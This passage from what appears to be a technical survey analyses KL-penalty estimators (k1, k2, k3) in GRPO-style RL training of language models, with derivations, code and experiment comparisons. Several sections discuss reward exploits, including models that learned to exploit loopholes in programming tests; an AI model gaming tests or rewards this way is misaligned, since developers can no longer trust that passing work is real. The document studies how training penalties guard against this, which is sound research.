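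The choice between reverse and forward KL matters when the penalty is meant to keep a model away from exploits. Suppose the reference policy gives an exploit a probability of one in a million, the exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy uses the exploit about 2% of the time with a reverse KL penalty and about 90% of the time with a forward KL penalty. Reverse KL averages the log-ratio between the policy and the reference over the policy's own outputs, so it is large when the policy often does something very rare under the reference. Forward KL averages over the reference's outputs, so it is large only when the policy makes those outputs much less likely, and keeping a tenth of the old behaviour is enough to hold it down.

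Forward KL preserves variety better than reverse KL. In the two-answer example, if A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0 and β is 0.02, B's probability is about 2 × 10⁻²² at the reverse-KL optimum and about 1% at the forward-KL optimum. These figures describe a single choice at the exact optimum. A training run may stop long before reaching it, and the model can't learn an exploit that it never samples.

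### Why k3 in reward fails

In the two-answer example with π at 0.8 and 0.2, putting k3 in the reward deducts 0.095 from A and 0.584 from B. The policy already gives B too little probability, and the larger deduction lowers that probability further. This happens because k3 is never negative. That property is useful in a measurement, but a penalty in the reward has to treat overused and neglected answers differently, as k1 does by changing sign.

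The damage is hard to see when π is close to the reference. In the coefficient table, an answer that π makes 10% more likely than the reference does receives a deduction of 0.004, and one it makes 10% less likely receives 0.006. Deductions that are nearly equal for every answer have almost no effect on the average update. The gradient formula shows the same cancellation. Forward and reverse KL have the same curvature where π equals ref, so the difference between their gradients vanishes to first order.

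| π(A), with ref(A) = 0.5 | Reverse-KL gradient | Forward-KL gradient | k3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0497 | 0.0500 | −0.0003 |
| 0.8 | 0.222 | 0.300 | −0.078 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.490 | −0.445 |

A run usually starts with π equal to ref, so this penalty does almost nothing at first. Once the reward has moved the policy some distance from ref, the penalty can push it further away, though it doesn't always. For example, if ref gave A a probability of 0.9 and π gave it 0.8, the gradient would be −0.030. The correct gradient is −0.130, so the penalty's gradient would have the right sign but be less than a quarter of the correct size.

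The quantity that k3 in reward minimises also has no lower bound, because the forward KL grows without limit as the policy abandons B, while the reverse KL stays bounded. No bounded reward can outweigh that, so for any positive β the objective favours a policy that abandons an answer the reference supports. This is consistent with the collapse that Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models with k3 in reward.

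### From a single choice to a whole answer

The derivations so far treat an answer as one choice, but training code usually computes the penalty token by token. Write d for a token's log-ratio:

d_t = log π(y_t | earlier tokens) − log ref(y_t | earlier tokens)

The log-ratio of the whole answer is the sum of the d's, and its score function is the sum of the tokens' score functions. Applying the single-choice formula to the whole answer gives

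∇KL(π‖ref) = E[ (Σ d_t) · (Σ ∇log π(y_t)) ]

Multiplying this out pairs every log-ratio with every token's score function. The pairs in which the log-ratio comes before the token average to zero, because the earlier log-ratio is already settled when the policy chooses the token. Tang and Munos call what remains the cumulative estimate:

∇KL(π‖ref) = E[ Σ_t (d_t + d_{t+1} + … + d_T) · ∇log π(y_t) ]

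A token-level penalty keeps only the first term in the bracket:

E[ Σ_t d_t · ∇log π(y_t) ]

In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the cumulative formula has 500,500 terms and the token-level formula has 1,000.

The missing terms can reverse the direction of an update. Let A and B be first tokens, with the same probabilities as before, and add a second token. After A, the policy and the reference agree about the second token. After B, the policy has drifted and its KL divergence at the second token is 2. The divergence of the whole answer is 0.193 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.593. Raising the odds of A increases the divergence at the first token but makes the drifted continuation less frequent. The true gradient for the first token's logit is therefore 0.222 − 0.16 × 2 = −0.098, where 0.16 is the rate at which the probability of B falls as the logit rises. A correct update would favour A. The token-level gradient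 is still 0.222, so descent favours B and sends the policy more often into the continuation where it has drifted. (The token-level penalty also acts on the second token and would gradually reduce the drift there.)

The equivalence between k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward depends on how each is implemented. Liu and colleagues derive it by treating the whole response as a single action. If the code squares the log-ratio of the whole response, k2 gives the full gradient, because the derivative of ½(Σ d_t)², where d_t is the log-ratio of token t, pairs every token's log-ratio with every token's gradient. If the code squares each token's log-ratio and then sums, the gradient pairs each token's log-ratio only with that token's own gradient. k1 in the reward also includes the terms that pair a token's gradient with later tokens' log-ratios when the algorithm credits each token with the rewards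 that follow it, or when it deducts the summed log-ratio from the whole response's score.

The forward-KL label for k3 in loss is accurate only for individual tokens. At each token, the average gradient is that of the forward KL between the two next-token distributions. But the policy wrote the preceding text, whereas the forward KL of whole answers averages over text written by the reference policy. Tang and Munos conclude that token-level k3 in loss doesn't give even a partial gradient of any sequence-level divergence they know of. Computing k3 on whole answers would avoid this but is rarely practical, because r can become very large. If the policy makes each of 500 tokens 2% less likely than the reference does, r for the whole answer is above 20,000.

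Shah and colleagues checked the sequence-level gradients in a small model whose exact gradient they could calculate. The model generates strings of zeros and ones, and the chance of a one depends on how many ones came before. Over 200 trials of 1,000 strings each, k1 in reward had little bias and k3 in reward had the most. k1 in loss had relatively low variance, but its bias was high because its average is zero whatever the true gradient is.

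Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, extend the analysis to any penalty that sums a function f of each token's ratio u = ref/π. The correct coefficient for token i is

Σ_{j≥i} f(u_j) − f′(u_i) · u_i

Differentiating the penalty as a local loss produces only the last term. For k3, that term is 1 − u_i. Adding k3's own value at the same token gives −log u_i, the correct reverse-KL coefficient for that token, and the k3 values of later tokens supply the rest. Correcting for stale samples with an importance weight doesn't restore the missing sum, because the weight adjusts for which policy generated the answer, not for an early token's effect on later penalties.

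Putting the penalty in the reward restores those later terms but creates a problem in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers to a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only in the KL deductions. The division then cancels β, so the penalty has full strength however small β is. Yao and colleagues therefore normalise the task rewards before subtracting β times the cumulative log-ratios.

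In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) recommend the token-level gradient for reasoning models, though they accept that the sequence-level one matches the stated objective. They argue that because reasoning traces are long and their rewards reliable, attributing to each token all the divergence from there to the end of the trace doesn't help. This is a claim about training performance, so it can't be proved or refuted with algebra. A developer who follows the advice is using a different penalty from the KL divergence of whole answers, even if every token's gradient is correct.

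### Repairs when the samples are fresh

For a single choice, or for each token taken separately, several small changes give both a correct logged value and a correct reverse-KL gradient. All of them assume that the samples come from the current policy.

One repair takes the value from k3 and the gradient from k2. The open training library verl calls it k3+. In simplified code:

```
k2 = 0.5 * (logp - logp_ref) ** 2
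k3 = (logp_ref - logp).exp() - 1 - (logp_ref - logp)
kl = k3.detach() + k2 - k2.detach()
```

The two k2 terms cancel in value but not in the derivative. In the two-answer example, `kl` averages 0.193 and its gradient averages 0.222.

The k3+ option existed in verl for some time before anyone could use it. MaxwellJryao (2026), in *[algo] fix* reported that it crashed at the first training step that computed a KL penalty, because the code passed on the name with its plus sign and then failed to recognise it. The fix, which verl adopted in April 2026, included a test that k3+ has exactly the same gradient as k2. However, one of its two usage examples puts k3+ in the reward, where the program uses only the value and not the k2 gradient, so the update is the same as for plain k3 in the reward.

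Zhang and Ba instead multiply k3 by the ratio π/[π], which equals 1, and call the result K3++. By the product rule, the coefficient becomes k3 + 1 − r. Since k3 is r − 1 − log r, this simplifies to −log r, the correct log-ratio. Their simpler K4 multiplies the ratio by a frozen copy of k1 and has the same coefficient. So k2, k3+, K3++ and K4 differ only in their logged values. On every fresh sample they all give the same derivative, which in the example is 0.094 for A and 0.733 for B.

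Multiplying the ratio by an unfrozen k1, as in the previous section, also gives the correct gradient on average, but its coefficient is the log-ratio plus 1. The extra 1 contributes zero on average but can add a lot of noise near the reference. When π assigns 0.55 to A and 0.45 to B, the average gradient is 0.050. The unfrozen version gives 0.493 for a sampled A and −0.492 for a sampled B, while K4 gives 0.043 and 0.058.

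Another fix, which needs no new formula, is to put the same estimate in both the reward and the loss. Shah and colleagues note that this recovers the full gradient, up to a normalising factor, because each placement supplies the part that the other lacks. For k3 in the example, the two parts are −0.078 and 0.300, which add up to 0.222.

Making KL estimates less noisy can reintroduce the original gradient error. Zhang and Ba propose computing the KL exactly over the k most likely tokens and sampling one token to represent the rest, which takes less memory than storing the whole vocabulary. Adding the exact part to a K4 estimate of the remainder gives the right value but the wrong gradient. In the two-answer example, treating A exactly and B by sampling gives a gradient of 0.382 instead of 0.222. The excess, 0.160, is the derivative of A's probability, so the faulty version moves probability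 from the most likely tokens to the unlikely ones. Zhang and Ba remove the error by subtracting a term whose value is zero and whose derivative equals the excess.

Applied token by token, none of the changes to the loss formula accounts for the effect of early tokens on later divergence. The cumulative formula does, and it takes only a running sum from the end of the answer backwards. With `logp` and `logp_ref` now holding one number per token:

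```
d      = (logp - logp_ref).detach()
future = d.flip(-1).cumsum(-1).flip(-1)
loss   = policy_loss + beta * (future * logp).sum(-1).mean()
```

The penalty term in this loss is a surrogate whose numerical value isn't useful, so the program has to log the KL separately, for example as `d.sum(-1).mean()`.

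## Three views: an error, a different regularizer, or a detail

Researchers disagree about k3 in the loss, the form that GRPO popularized. Its average gradient at each token is that of the forward KL, not the stated reverse KL. Some researchers call this a bug, others treat forward KL as a legitimate regularizer, and others think the two directions are too similar for the choice to matter. These views overlap. Tang and Munos argue most strongly that it is an error, but they also argue that the error often makes little difference. Nobody defends k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward.

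### The case that k3 in the loss is an error

Tang and Munos call the regularizing effect of k3 in the loss "completely incidental". The effect comes entirely from the control variate. The weight λ on that term affects only the noise when k3 is used to measure the KL, but it sets the strength of the penalty when k3 is used in the loss.

These two roles of λ conflict in the two-answer example. With π at 0.8 and 0.2 and ref at 0.5 each, λ = 0.74 removes the noise completely, because the estimate is 0.193 whichever answer the policy draws, but it would also cut the penalty's force by about a quarter. With π at 0.99 and 0.01, the noise-free λ is 0.09. A programmer who kept tuning λ for the best measurement would therefore weaken the penalty most when the policy had drifted furthest.

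This argument shows that nobody chose the force deliberately, but not that the force is bad. GRPO fixes λ at 1, and at that value the gradient for a single choice is the gradient of a well-known divergence. Tang and Munos argue only that a developer who wants the stated penalty doesn't get it from this code, not that KL penalties are important.

Liu and colleagues object to the reasoning behind the choice. They call it a "category error" to pick a loss because it is a good measurement, and they give k1 as a counterexample. The DeepSeekMath paper justifies k3 on the grounds that it is unbiased, which would justify k1 equally well, so their criticism of that justification is decisive.

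Liu and colleagues are milder about the penalty itself, conceding that its weak pull on answers the policy already favours "might offer practical benefits in some scenarios". They also call reward normalization a useful heuristic, even though they accept that it biases the gradient. Since they tolerate that bias, their case against k3 has to rest on the particular effect of its bias, which is to pull weakly on overused answers and very strongly on neglected ones.

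Shah and colleagues argue more generally that an update that isn't the gradient of the desired objective leads to the wrong optimum, and that following a "non-conservative vector field" is "a recipe for instability". A field is conservative if it is the gradient of some function. If it isn't, the updates don't minimize any single function, and the policy could in principle circle an optimum without settling.

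Token-level k3 in the loss does produce such a field, as an example with two-token answers shows. One logit, θ, sets the odds of A against B as the first token, and another, φ, sets the odds for the second token after B. The penalty's average push on θ depends only on the first token, so changing φ doesn't affect it. The average push on φ is proportional to the probability of B, because φ matters only after the policy writes B, so raising θ weakens that push. If both pushes were slopes of one function, these two cross-effects would have to be equal, and they aren't.

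k2 computed token by token also fails this test, even though it has the correct reverse-KL coefficient at every token. The objection therefore applies to most token-level penalties and is no particular reason to prefer k2 to k3. The field is also harmless in this small example, since each push moves its own token's distribution towards the reference and the only resting point is π = ref. The example doesn't guarantee the same for a neural network, which shares parameters among all its tokens. But Shah and colleagues themselves classify k3 in the loss as stable in their training runs.

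### The case that it is a different, valid regularizer

Once the policy has sampled a batch of answers, the optimizer can change only their probabilities. It can lower k1 on that batch without limit by making the sampled answers less likely. k3 is never negative, and it is zero only where π and ref give the answer the same probability, so reducing it on a fixed batch pulls the probability of every sampled answer towards its reference value. k3 is therefore a coherent penalty, whatever the reason for choosing it.

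Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, give k3 a pedigree. They show that its average is exactly the unnormalized KL, a version of the divergence for quantities that need not sum to one:

UKL(π‖ref) = Σ π · log(π/ref) + Σ (ref − π)

The last sum is a mass correction, which accounts for any difference in total probability between π and ref. If each π(y) could vary freely, minimizing the ordinary term, π · log(π/ref), would shrink every probability to ref/e, about 37% of its reference value. Adding the correction moves the minimum to π = ref. A loss on a handful of sampled answers has a similar problem, because the loss itself does not require all the probabilities to sum to one.

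This derivation supports k3 less than it first appears to. A language model's probabilities always sum to one, so the mass correction is zero and the unnormalized reverse KL equals the ordinary one. The two therefore have the same gradient, and Zhang and colleagues' gradient for the unnormalized reverse KL uses the log-ratio, not the 1 − ref/π that comes from differentiating k3 in the loss.

They also say that GRPO's KL term omits an importance weight. They present this as a problem with stale samples, but it matters with fresh ones too. With fresh samples, the missing weight is the ratio π/[π], and including it makes the penalty follow the reverse KL at each token, as in K3++.

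Their framework does include a loss shaped like k3 with a forward-KL gradient, w − log w − 1, where w is π divided by the policy that generated the samples. In their method that earlier policy is also the reference, so the samples come from the distribution that a forward KL averages over, and differentiating the loss directly gives the correct gradient. GRPO instead compares the policy with a separate frozen model that generated none of the answers. Tang and Munos acknowledge the overlap with this work but say their message differs, because they see "a bug rather than a design".

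The better defence of k3 in the loss is to drop the reverse KL as a target and argue for forward KL directly. Respectable precedents exist. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) writes out a forward-KL objective beside the usual one, and Lambert describes that direction as closer to the objectives used for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a whole family of penalties to which both directions belong. An f-divergence has the form

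D(π, ref) = Σ ref · f(π/ref)

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL, and f(t) = −log t gives forward KL.

This form yields both optimal policies from one condition. A little extra probability on an answer earns its reward R and costs β · f′(π/ref). At the optimum the net gain must be the same constant, c, for every answer that keeps some probability, since otherwise moving probability between answers would improve the objective:

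R − β · f′(π/ref) = c

For reverse KL, f′(t) is 1 + log t, and the condition gives π proportional to ref · exp(R/β). For forward KL, f′(t) is −1/t, and the condition gives π = β · ref/(c − R).

Suppose two answers are equally likely under ref, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. Under reverse KL, the odds favor the rewarded answer by exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1. Under forward KL, the probabilities sum to one when c is about 1.0525, which gives the rewarded answer a probability of 0.05/0.0525, or about 95%, and the other answer 0.05/1.0525, or about 4.8%.

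| β | Losing answer's share, reverse KL | Losing answer's share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴²% | 0.5% |

For small β, the lower-reward answer's share of probability shrinks in proportion to β under forward KL and exponentially under reverse KL. This gives developers a good reason to prefer forward KL if they want a model to keep several ways of answering, but it may not if they want the model to stop giving wrong answers. Yao and colleagues suspect that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

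Only part of the theoretical case for safety holds for forward KL. Cho and colleagues' guarantee still applies: if safety and task success are independent, the rate of safe answers doesn't change, because the ratio π/ref depends only on the reward in both optima. The protection against rare exploits, such as the one-in-a-million exploit in the previous section, is lost.

k3 in the loss also isn't quite the forward KL that these works analyse. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses forward KL because all its training answers come from the reference policy, and notes that an unbiased gradient requires such samples. GRPO samples from the current policy, so, as the previous section explained, its penalty is a hybrid that averages a per-token forward KL over text the current policy generated.

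One argument for the hybrid is that it constrains the policy on text the policy now produces, whereas a true forward KL constrains it only on text the reference would have produced. But anyone who defends the hybrid this way can't also rely on the closed-form optimum for whole answers.

### Penalties with bounded gradients

If the stated reverse KL is only one option among many, a developer may prefer a penalty that can't produce huge updates. Liu and colleagues suggest this where stability is the priority, and their example is the MiniMax-01 loss, named after a 2025 language model. They derive it from half the sum of squared differences between the two sets of probabilities:

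½ Σ (π − ref)²

Its gradient is E[(π − ref) · ∇log π], so the coefficient on the score function always lies between −1 and 1. With π at 0.8 and 0.2 and ref at 0.5 each, it is 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. (Liu and colleagues print the corresponding loss with a minus sign. A program that minimizes its loss has to remove that sign, or the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.)

Total variation, another f-divergence, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. Its coefficient is +½ for any answer that is more likely under the policy than under the reference model and −½ for any answer that is less likely, however large the difference.

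The next table compares these penalties on two problems. The first is a choice between two equally likely answers, with β = 0.1. In the second, ref uses an exploit once in a million times and otherwise gives a single ordinary answer. The last column shows the penalty for a policy that uses the exploit 90% of the time.

| Penalty | Coefficient | Losing answer's share at the optimum | Cost of 90% exploit use |
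|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log(π/ref) | 0.005% | 12.1β |
| Forward KL | 1 − ref/π | 4.8% | 2.3β |
| Total variation | +½ or −½ | 0 | 0.9β |
| Squared difference | π − ref | 0 | 0.81β |

If the exploit earns 1 and the ordinary answer 0, using the exploit 90% of the time gains 0.9 in reward. At β = 0.1, only the reverse KL penalty is larger than that gain. The bounded penalties also do nothing to preserve the losing answer at this β, because the penalty for abandoning it is limited. That limit makes them stable, but it also prevents them from doing the two things an anchor is supposed to do.

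The squared difference also barely registers large relative changes in rare tokens. If the policy raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the coefficient is about 0.001, while the log-ratio is 6.9. For whole answers, the coefficient is close to zero everywhere because every long answer is improbable. For example, 500 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻²³. This penalty therefore makes sense only when applied token by token.

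### The case that it is a detail

Near the reference, the two directions of KL are almost the same function. Zhang and colleagues expand the divergence for a small parameter change Δ and obtain

KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to the parameters. The other direction has the same expansion. In the two-answer example, F is 0.25 at the reference, so the formula predicts a KL of 0.005 when the logit moves by 0.2. The exact values are 0.00498 for reverse KL and 0.00499 for forward KL. Liu and colleagues call reliance on such approximations "the Taylor trap", but it is only a trap for a policy that has moved some distance.

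*CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilizing reinforcement learning for language models, argues that the two forms "often lead to similar results in practice" because their gradients differ little while probability ratios stay close to 1. It uses forward KL for convenience, since it needs no importance sampling and splits cleanly into per-token terms. Tang and Munos similarly expect no significant practical difference for the reference policy while the KL is low, though they suspect that the difference could matter in long training runs.

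*CPGD*'s claim concerns drift from the policy that generated the current batch. Training continually replaces that policy, so the ratios have little time to grow, whereas a frozen reference stays fixed for the whole run. Even for drift from the sampling policy, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) challenges the equivalence, reporting steadier learning but lower final performance with forward KL.

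Some tokens can be far from the reference even when the average KL is low. An average of 0.005 per token over a 1,000-token answer could mean that every token moved slightly, in which case the direction is irrelevant. It could also mean that 990 tokens are unchanged and ten have a KL of 0.5 each, which is large enough for the directions to differ. Those ten could include the tokens where the model decides whether to refuse a request.

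Another argument doesn't depend on the policy staying close to the reference. According to Shah and colleagues, GX-Chen and others (2026) found that the variety a policy retains depends mainly on the penalty's strength and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities, and less on the direction of KL. The example with two equally likely answers supports this, since forward KL with β = 0.1 and reverse KL with β = 0.33 both leave the losing answer with a probability of 4.8%. A developer who tunes β by watching the results could therefore end up with the same policy using either direction.

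That equivalence fails when one β has to cover several situations. Retuning β can match the two penalties on an ordinary choice, but they still differ widely on an exploit that the reference almost never uses. With β = 0.33, reverse KL limits the one-in-a-million exploit to about 0.002% of answers, while forward KL with β = 0.1 allows it in about 90%.

Perhaps something other than the penalty keeps the model close to the original. A low learning rate limits how much the model can change in a short run, and PPO's clipping discourages large changes within a batch. But neither refers to the original model, so small changes can add up. If a token's probability rises by 20% on each batch, which is about where clipping usually takes effect, it is 38 times higher after 20 batches.

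Zhang and colleagues go further and periodically replace the reference with the current policy, to keep updates small "while avoiding over-regularization toward the initial checkpoint". Small updates add up here too. In the two-answer example, ten resets that each allow a logit shift of 0.2 raise the probability of A from 50% to 88%. Each step has a KL of at most 0.005, but the final policy has a reverse KL of 0.33 from the original. Resetting the reference is a reasonable way to steady training, but it deliberately gives up the anchor to vetted behaviour.

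In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether some training needs the KL penalty at all. Their task is to shorten mathematical reasoning without losing accuracy. They argue that a program can check correctness and length directly, so there is no learned reward model for the KL term to protect. The term "may be unnecessary" and may hold back useful updates, and removing it frees the memory used by the reference model. If they are right, the direction of the term's gradient hardly matters in such training.

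Their argument is convincing for the purpose they name, but it doesn't cover behaviour the checker never tests, such as refusals, and it depends on the checker having no loopholes the model can exploit. The programming tasks of Golechha and colleagues also had automatic tests, and the models learned to exploit their loopholes. A developer who drops the KL term in that kind of training needs some other protection.

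### Findings that would settle the disagreement

Whether a recipe contains an error depends on what its developers meant to optimize, which their documents can show. The DeepSeekMath paper states the reverse KL in its objective, so the objective and the gradient don't match. The same line of code would be a design choice if another team had compared both directions and kept the token-level forward KL on purpose.

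To tell whether the mismatch is large enough to matter in a given run, researchers would need the full distribution of ref/π over sampled tokens at several points in training. If nearly all the ratios stay between 0.9 and 1.1, including those at refusals and other consequential choices, the two gradients are practically interchangeable. If a small group of tokens had extreme ratios, the difference would be harder to dismiss as a detail, even with a low average KL.

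To test whether adjusting a KL penalty's strength can substitute for changing its direction, an experiment has to tune β separately for each direction, because comparing them at the same β mixes the two effects. It should then take models that reach the same reward and compare how often they use a rare exploit, whether they still refuse dangerous requests, and how varied their answers are, since the reward doesn't measure these behaviours. If the retuned models match on all three, direction is a detail. If forward KL preserves more variety but allows more exploits, both penalties are valid, and a developer has to decide whether less variety or more exploits is worse.

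Such a comparison also needs a run with β = 0. If that run stays equally close to the reference and behaves the same way, the policy stays close because of the learning rate, the clipping or the shortness of the run, rather than because of either KL penalty.

To test the worry about non-conservative updates, researchers could switch off the reward, start from a policy some distance from the reference, and apply only the token-level penalty. If the policy returned steadily to the reference, the missing objective would be a theoretical problem rather than a practical one, at least for the penalty alone. Shah and colleagues' warning would gain support if the policy cycled or stopped somewhere else. Running the same test with k2 would then show whether the cause is k3 or the token-level shortcut that both share.

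## Whether the choice changes the trained model: the experiments

The form of the KL penalty can make a large difference to a trained model. Putting k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward does the clearest damage. In experiments that compare k3 in the loss with a correct reverse-KL gradient, the correct gradient sometimes gives a more accurate model and sometimes makes no difference, and in one setting forward KL performs clearly better.

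Tang and Munos, Liu et al., Shah et al., and Zhang and Ba trained ordinary language models, which write an answer one token at a time. Ou, Han et al. (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, trained a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over many passes.

| Study | Models | Task | Penalties compared |
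|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Munos | Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics; imitating a 70B model | k1 in loss, k3 in loss, correct gradient |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B | Mathematics | None; k1, k2 and k3 in loss |
| Shah and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics; predicting what code does | None; k1 and k3, each in reward or loss |
| Zhang and Ba | Qwen2.5-3B | Answering questions with a search engine | k3 in loss; nearly exact forward and reverse KL |
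| Ou and colleagues | LLaDA-8B | 4×4 Sudoku | k1, k2 and k3 in loss |

A penalty can do harm because its gradient is biased, meaning the average gradient points to the wrong target, or because it is noisy, meaning individual batches give gradients far from the average. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the bias.

### Training on the penalty alone

The simplest test removes the reward, so that only the penalty changes the policy. Tang and Munos ran it on their simulated problem with 100 possible answers. They gave the reference policy random logits, added random noise to those logits to get the starting policy, and estimated each gradient from four samples. Over 100 repetitions, the correct gradient reduced the reverse KL. Differentiating k3 also reduced it, but more slowly. The reduction makes sense because forward KL is also minimized at π = ref. Differentiating k1 increased the reverse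 KL, probably because the updates average zero and the policy drifts at random.

They then added random rewards, started the policy at the reference, and measured its final distance from the optimum of the stated objective. With the correct gradient, increasing the samples from 4 to 16 to 64 brought the policy closer to that optimum. With k3 in the loss, the distance levelled off at a higher value because that gradient leads to the forward-KL optimum instead. In this small problem, more samples reduced the harm from sampling noise but could not remove the harm from the wrong gradient.

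For the language-model version of the test, Tang and Munos used distillation. They trained an 8B Llama to imitate a 70B Llama, the reference policy, by minimizing the reverse KL on about 7,500 prompts from MATH, a set of competition problems. When both were computed token by token, the correct gradient steadily lowered the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Crediting each token with the divergence that followed it worked better than either, and the fastest runs combined this with noise reduction.

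This is strong evidence that k3 in the loss minimizes reverse KL poorly when two models are far apart, but weaker evidence that it produces a worse model. The comparison measured reverse KL, which is not what k3 in the loss minimizes. The results might have looked different under forward KL, and the comparison doesn't include the student's accuracy. Noise may also explain part of the failure, since k3's gradient depends heavily on tokens that the student rarely writes, and four samples will usually miss them.

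In ordinary alignment training, unlike in distillation, the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Distillation therefore shows what happens at distances from the reference that a short run with a reward may never reach.

### How a gradient that averages zero does damage

On average, putting k1 in the loss has the same effect as using no penalty. Liu and colleagues' 1.5B model also behaved this way in practice. With their 7B model, the run with k1 in the loss at first followed the run without a penalty, then suddenly moved further from the reference. Reward and accuracy stayed broadly similar between the two runs, so a developer watching only those would have missed the jump.

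Shah and colleagues got worse results with k1 in the loss. They trained two models on MATH at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and compared them with runs that had no penalty. Llama-3.1-8B became unstable at every value except 0.1. Qwen2.5-7B was more robust, but the paper is inconsistent about which values made it unstable. The caption under the training curves lists 0.1 and 1 as unstable, while the text lists 0.1 as stable. Changing 0.1 to 0.3 in either place would remove the inconsistency.

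The noise from this penalty is proportional to β, so Llama should have been safer at 0.05 than at 0.1. It wasn't, which suggests that whether a particular run fails depends on chance. One run at each β is enough to show that k1 in the loss is dangerous, but not to find a safe β.

The mechanism is easiest to see in the advantages. Shah and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and compared each answer's reward with the average of the other four. If three of the five are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a wrong one has 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. k1 in the loss pushes every sampled answer down with weight β. If the code averages both terms in the same way, this is equivalent to subtracting β from every advantage:

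| β | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.75 |
| 0.05 | +0.45 | −0.80 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.75 |

At β = 1, the update lowers the probability of correct answers too, but by less than it lowers that of wrong ones. With unlimited samples this would do no harm, because the downward push common to all answers cancels. In a finite batch, the probability taken from the sampled answers goes to answers the policy did not sample, which can include nonsense.

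When Ou and colleagues put k1 in the loss, their model's reward on Sudoku rose at first, then fluctuated violently and fell to zero midway through training. The logged KL went far below zero, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. Noise only partly explains the collapse, because they used each batch for eight updates. After the first update, the answers come from an older version of the model, so the gradient of k1 no longer has to average zero, and the optimizer can keep lowering the loss by making the same answers less and less likely.

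### Noise from k3

In the same Sudoku experiment, k3 in the loss also failed. The reward stayed low, and the gradient had rare but extreme spikes. Only k2 trained stably, and it reached the highest reward.

A diffusion model doesn't provide a probability for each token given the earlier ones, so Ou and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole answer and used it in the penalty formulas. This causes trouble because r can become enormous for whole answers. If the policy's log-probability for each of 256 tokens is 0.05 lower than the reference's, the coefficient is −12.8 for k2 and about −360,000 for k3, which is large enough for a single such answer to potentially wreck a training run.

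The failure comes from noise. The forward KL is a good target, but a few samples can't give a usable estimate of its gradient when one sample can outweigh hundreds of thousands of others. GRPO on an ordinary language model avoids the worst of this noise because it exponentiates the log-ratio of one token at a time. Results from Ou and colleagues also support this explanation. When they replaced k3 with k2 in an older token-by-token method for diffusion models, accuracy changed little, going from 26.7% to 26.3% for answers of 128 tokens, from 24.1% to 23.1% for 256, and from 15.9% to 18.8% for 512. The choice was decisive in their own whole-answer method, which scored between 80% and 93% with k2.

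Token-level noise can still lower a model's scores. Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and tested it on seven question sets. With k3 in the loss, the model averaged 34.8%. Replacing k3 with the forward-KL version of their top-k estimate, which is exact for the reference model's 32 most likely tokens and sampled for the rest, raised the average to 42.3%. At each token, the gradients of both penalties average to the gradient of the forward KL, so the penalties differ only in noise.

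A small bias did much less harm in this setting. Leaving out the sampled token slightly biases the top-k estimate, but the score fell only from 42.3% to 42.2%.

### k3 in the reward

Putting k3 in the reward gave the worst results of any form Shah and colleagues tried. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both collapsed, partly or completely, at all four values of β. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the combination of high bias and high variance, but the earlier analysis of this form showed that the bias alone could be enough to cause collapse.

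Another experiment supports the view that the bias was to blame. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which completes the gradient. The reward term that had wrecked the earlier runs did no visible damage. The model beat the one trained with k3 in the loss alone and had the best results of all on subjects outside mathematics.

The comparison is imperfect because the loss term also removes some noise. For each token, the r in the reward's coefficient cancels the −r in the loss's coefficient. The r terms from the answer's other tokens remain in that token's coefficient, but they did not make the run fail.

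The same experiment included a model trained with k1 in both the reward and the loss. The loss term adds only noise, yet this model performed about as well as the others with correct gradients. The noise from k1 in the loss therefore seems to have done little harm for Qwen at β = 0.1, which is more consistent with the paper's text than with the caption.

### k3 in the loss against the correct gradient

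Developers mostly choose between k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, and a penalty with the correct reverse-KL gradient. Tang and Munos trained Llama 3.1 8B with each, rewarding it when its answer to a MATH problem matched the known solution. They plotted training reward against sequence-level KL, which shows how much reward each method obtained at a given distance from the reference. The two curves were similar at β = 0.001 and at other values of β. With k1 in the loss, the model moved further from the reference for the same reward than with either of the other methods.

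Comparing the forms at equal distance also controls for their different strengths at the same β. The result supports the view that the direction of KL matters little in short runs. Tang and Munos attribute it to the low divergence, which they connect with strong regularization. But β = 0.001 is a very weak penalty. At the optimum, one extra point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The policy probably stayed close to the reference because training was short and the steps were small.

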